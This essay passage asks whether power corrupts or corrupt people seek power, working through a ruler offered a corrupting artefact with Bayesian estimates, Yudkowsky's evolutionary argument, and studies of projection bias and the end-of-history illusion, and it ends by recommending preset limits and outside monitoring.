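Ajeya Cotra, who researches risks from AI, reaches a similar view in *Does power corrupt?* She thinks that Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency exchange founder imprisoned for fraud, was much the same person before and after he had billions. She suspects that naturally corrupt people tend to gain power more reliably than power corrupts people. The two patterns lead to nearly opposite advice. If power corrupts, a good person should avoid it, but if corrupt people seek it, good people should seek it too, to offset their influence. Cotra accepts that power has other dangers, such as flatterers who distort what the powerful believe.

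A reader replied to Cotra that selection is also a reason for self-doubt, because people don't know their own characters perfectly. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to being bad at heart, and bad people are k times as likely as others to gain power. If this person gains power, the chance that they are bad becomes

0.1k / (0.1k + 0.9)

This is about 31% if k is 4 and 50% if k is 9.

Suppose the ruler is in this position, and that if she is bad she will choose conquest. She can judge the outcomes only by the goals she believes she has, so she should still accept the artefact as long as her total chance of becoming a conqueror is below 60%. That total includes the chance that she is already bad (selection), so the chance that she is good and the artefact corrupts her must be less than 60% minus the chance that she is already bad.

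| How many times likelier bad people are to gain power | Chance that she is bad, given that she has gained it | Highest acceptable chance of corruption if she is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 56% |
| 4 | 31% | 42% |
| 9 | 50% | 20% |
| 13.5 | 60% | 0% |

With these numbers, Cotra's advice holds even if bad people are considerably more likely than others to gain power. It is much less reliable when the power is greater. If the artefact were ten times as strong, and the extra strength made conquest far worse but relief no better, the ruler should refuse it at any risk above 15%. Her risk would be 18% even if bad people were only twice as likely as others to gain such power.

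The right value of k depends on how she got the offer. If the artefact was assigned by lottery, k is 1 and she learns nothing about herself from the offer. If bad people gain power only because they try harder, she should worry about how hard she tried. Someone who schemed for years to get the artefact has more reason to doubt herself than someone who found it in a cave.

### The belief that one would use power well

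The ruler may feel sure that she isn't one of the bad ones. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, argues that this feeling is weak evidence. He suggests that humans evolved to believe sincerely that they would rule better than the people in charge, and then to exploit power once they had it, because ancestors who did this, without having to plan it, left more descendants. This theory predicts Boromir's confidence that true-hearted men would resist the Ring, whether or not he was right.

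Suppose that 98% of people who would use power well feel sure that they would, and so do 95% of people who would abuse it. If the ruler starts with a 30% chance of abusing it, feeling sure lowers this only to

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.98) ≈ 0.29

Yudkowsky concludes that people should follow a rule against cheating to seize power, even when seizing it seems best for everyone. He limits the rule to humans because he thinks evolution built the tendency into human brains, and he would not expect an artificial agent to have it unless someone put it there. His evolutionary explanation is speculative, and the experiments don't test it, but the point about evidence holds for any cause that makes good and bad candidates equally confident.

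A 2026 forum argument gives far more reason for hope about people who might control superintelligent AI. Its premises are that most people care somewhat about others, and that past rulers behaved badly largely because they feared rivals, needed their subjects' labour and heard lies from their advisers. On this view, someone with completely secure power and an honest, highly capable AI adviser would have none of these problems, and would probably become a better person over decades of reflection. Nobody has ever held such power, so no historical case tests this directly. On the same view, competing for power tends to make people worse, so the argument gives little comfort to the ruler, who faces bandits and rival neighbours.

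### How well people predict their own changes

If power does change people, they may not see it coming. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), the economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin argue that people expect their future tastes to be too much like their present ones. In the simplest form of their model, a person predicts that a later self will value an outcome at

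(1 − α) × (its later utility) + α × (its present utility)

where α is 0 for someone who predicts perfectly and 1 for someone who expects no change.

Their evidence includes an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, who asked office workers to choose a snack to eat at a set time a week later. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack.

| | Hungry when choosing | Not hungry when choosing |
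|---|---|---|
| Would receive it when hungry | 78% | 56% |
| Would receive it when not hungry | 42% | 26% |

The workers allowed for how hungry they would be the following week. But their hunger on the day they chose, which should have been irrelevant, also shifted the results by 16 to 22 points. In a later study of catalogue orders for cold-weather clothing, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang found that a 30°F drop on the day of the order made a return about 4% more likely.

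Even a small bias would mislead the ruler. If α is between about 0.18 and one third, she expects her later self to prefer compromise, and if it is above one third, she expects relief. In either case she accepts the artefact and gets conquest. She may know exactly what the artefact does and still not believe that conquest will appeal to her.

Other explanations fit some of this evidence. Americans buy more convertibles on warm, sunny days, but the researchers who found this noted that the weather might simply draw buyers' attention to the pleasure of an open roof. Hunger and cold are also temporary and familiar to most people. Someone who mispredicts a familiar state will probably do no better with a permanent and unfamiliar one, but these studies don't measure how much worse they would do.

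Research on the *end-of-history illusion* looks at slower changes. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and tastes. Some described how they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how they would change over the next ten. At every age, people expected less change than those ten years older remembered. In another of their studies, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but $80 to see today the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

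The surveys compared one group's forecasts with another group's memories and did not follow anyone for ten years. People may exaggerate how much they have changed, especially if they like to think they have improved. Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura (2022) found a larger gap between remembered and expected change among Americans than among Japanese people, so the gap may partly reflect how a culture encourages people to see themselves.

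Part of the gap in the surveys could also be statistical. Someone who expects to change but doesn't know in which direction may sensibly give today's answers as their best guess, so their forecast would show no change even though they expected plenty. This explains the ticket prices less easily, because someone who expected their tastes to change in an unknown direction should pay less for a concert in ten years.

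### Deciding with a poor forecast

An agent who can't trust its own forecast should rely more on what happened to others. If six in ten earlier owners of an artefact became conquerors, and the ruler puts her own risk at two in ten, she should move her estimate much closer to six in ten. To think herself an exception, she would need a specific reason other than good intentions or confidence, since the earlier owners probably had both. If projection bias affects her, her own estimate is also more likely to be too low than too high.

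Being unsure about the risk is not in itself a reason to refuse. Suppose she thinks the chance of a change is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. If she must take or leave a single offer, only the average chance of 50% matters, and accepting is worth 25, which is better than the 10 she gets by refusing. But if she could find out which figure was right before deciding, she would accept at 20%, for a value of 70, and refuse at 80%, for a value of 10. That averages 40, so she should be willing to give up as much as 15 to find out.

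She might do so by waiting to see what happens to other owners, or by borrowing a much weaker artefact for a short time. Someone else would have to judge the results, because a change in her goals could also change what she counted as a warning sign. The borrowed artefact would also have to resemble the real one. In the experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, leaders' behaviour with one follower and three options often failed to predict what they did with more power.

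*Don't go bankrupt, don't go rogue* suggests treating one's goals like money in a casino. Suppose a coin flip has an even chance of tripling a bet or losing it. Someone who bets everything each time has the highest expected winnings, but less than one chance in a thousand of having anything left after ten flips. Betting a quarter of one's money each time gives the fastest long-run growth and never risks everything. The post recommends the same restraint with power, which means taking moderate amounts and turning down positions likely to change what one wants.

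Unlike a gambler, though, an agent that loses a little each time may stop minding the losses, as Gandhi does in the thought experiment with the hundred pills. An agent that takes power in small steps therefore also needs a limit, set before the first step and monitored by someone who isn't taking the power.
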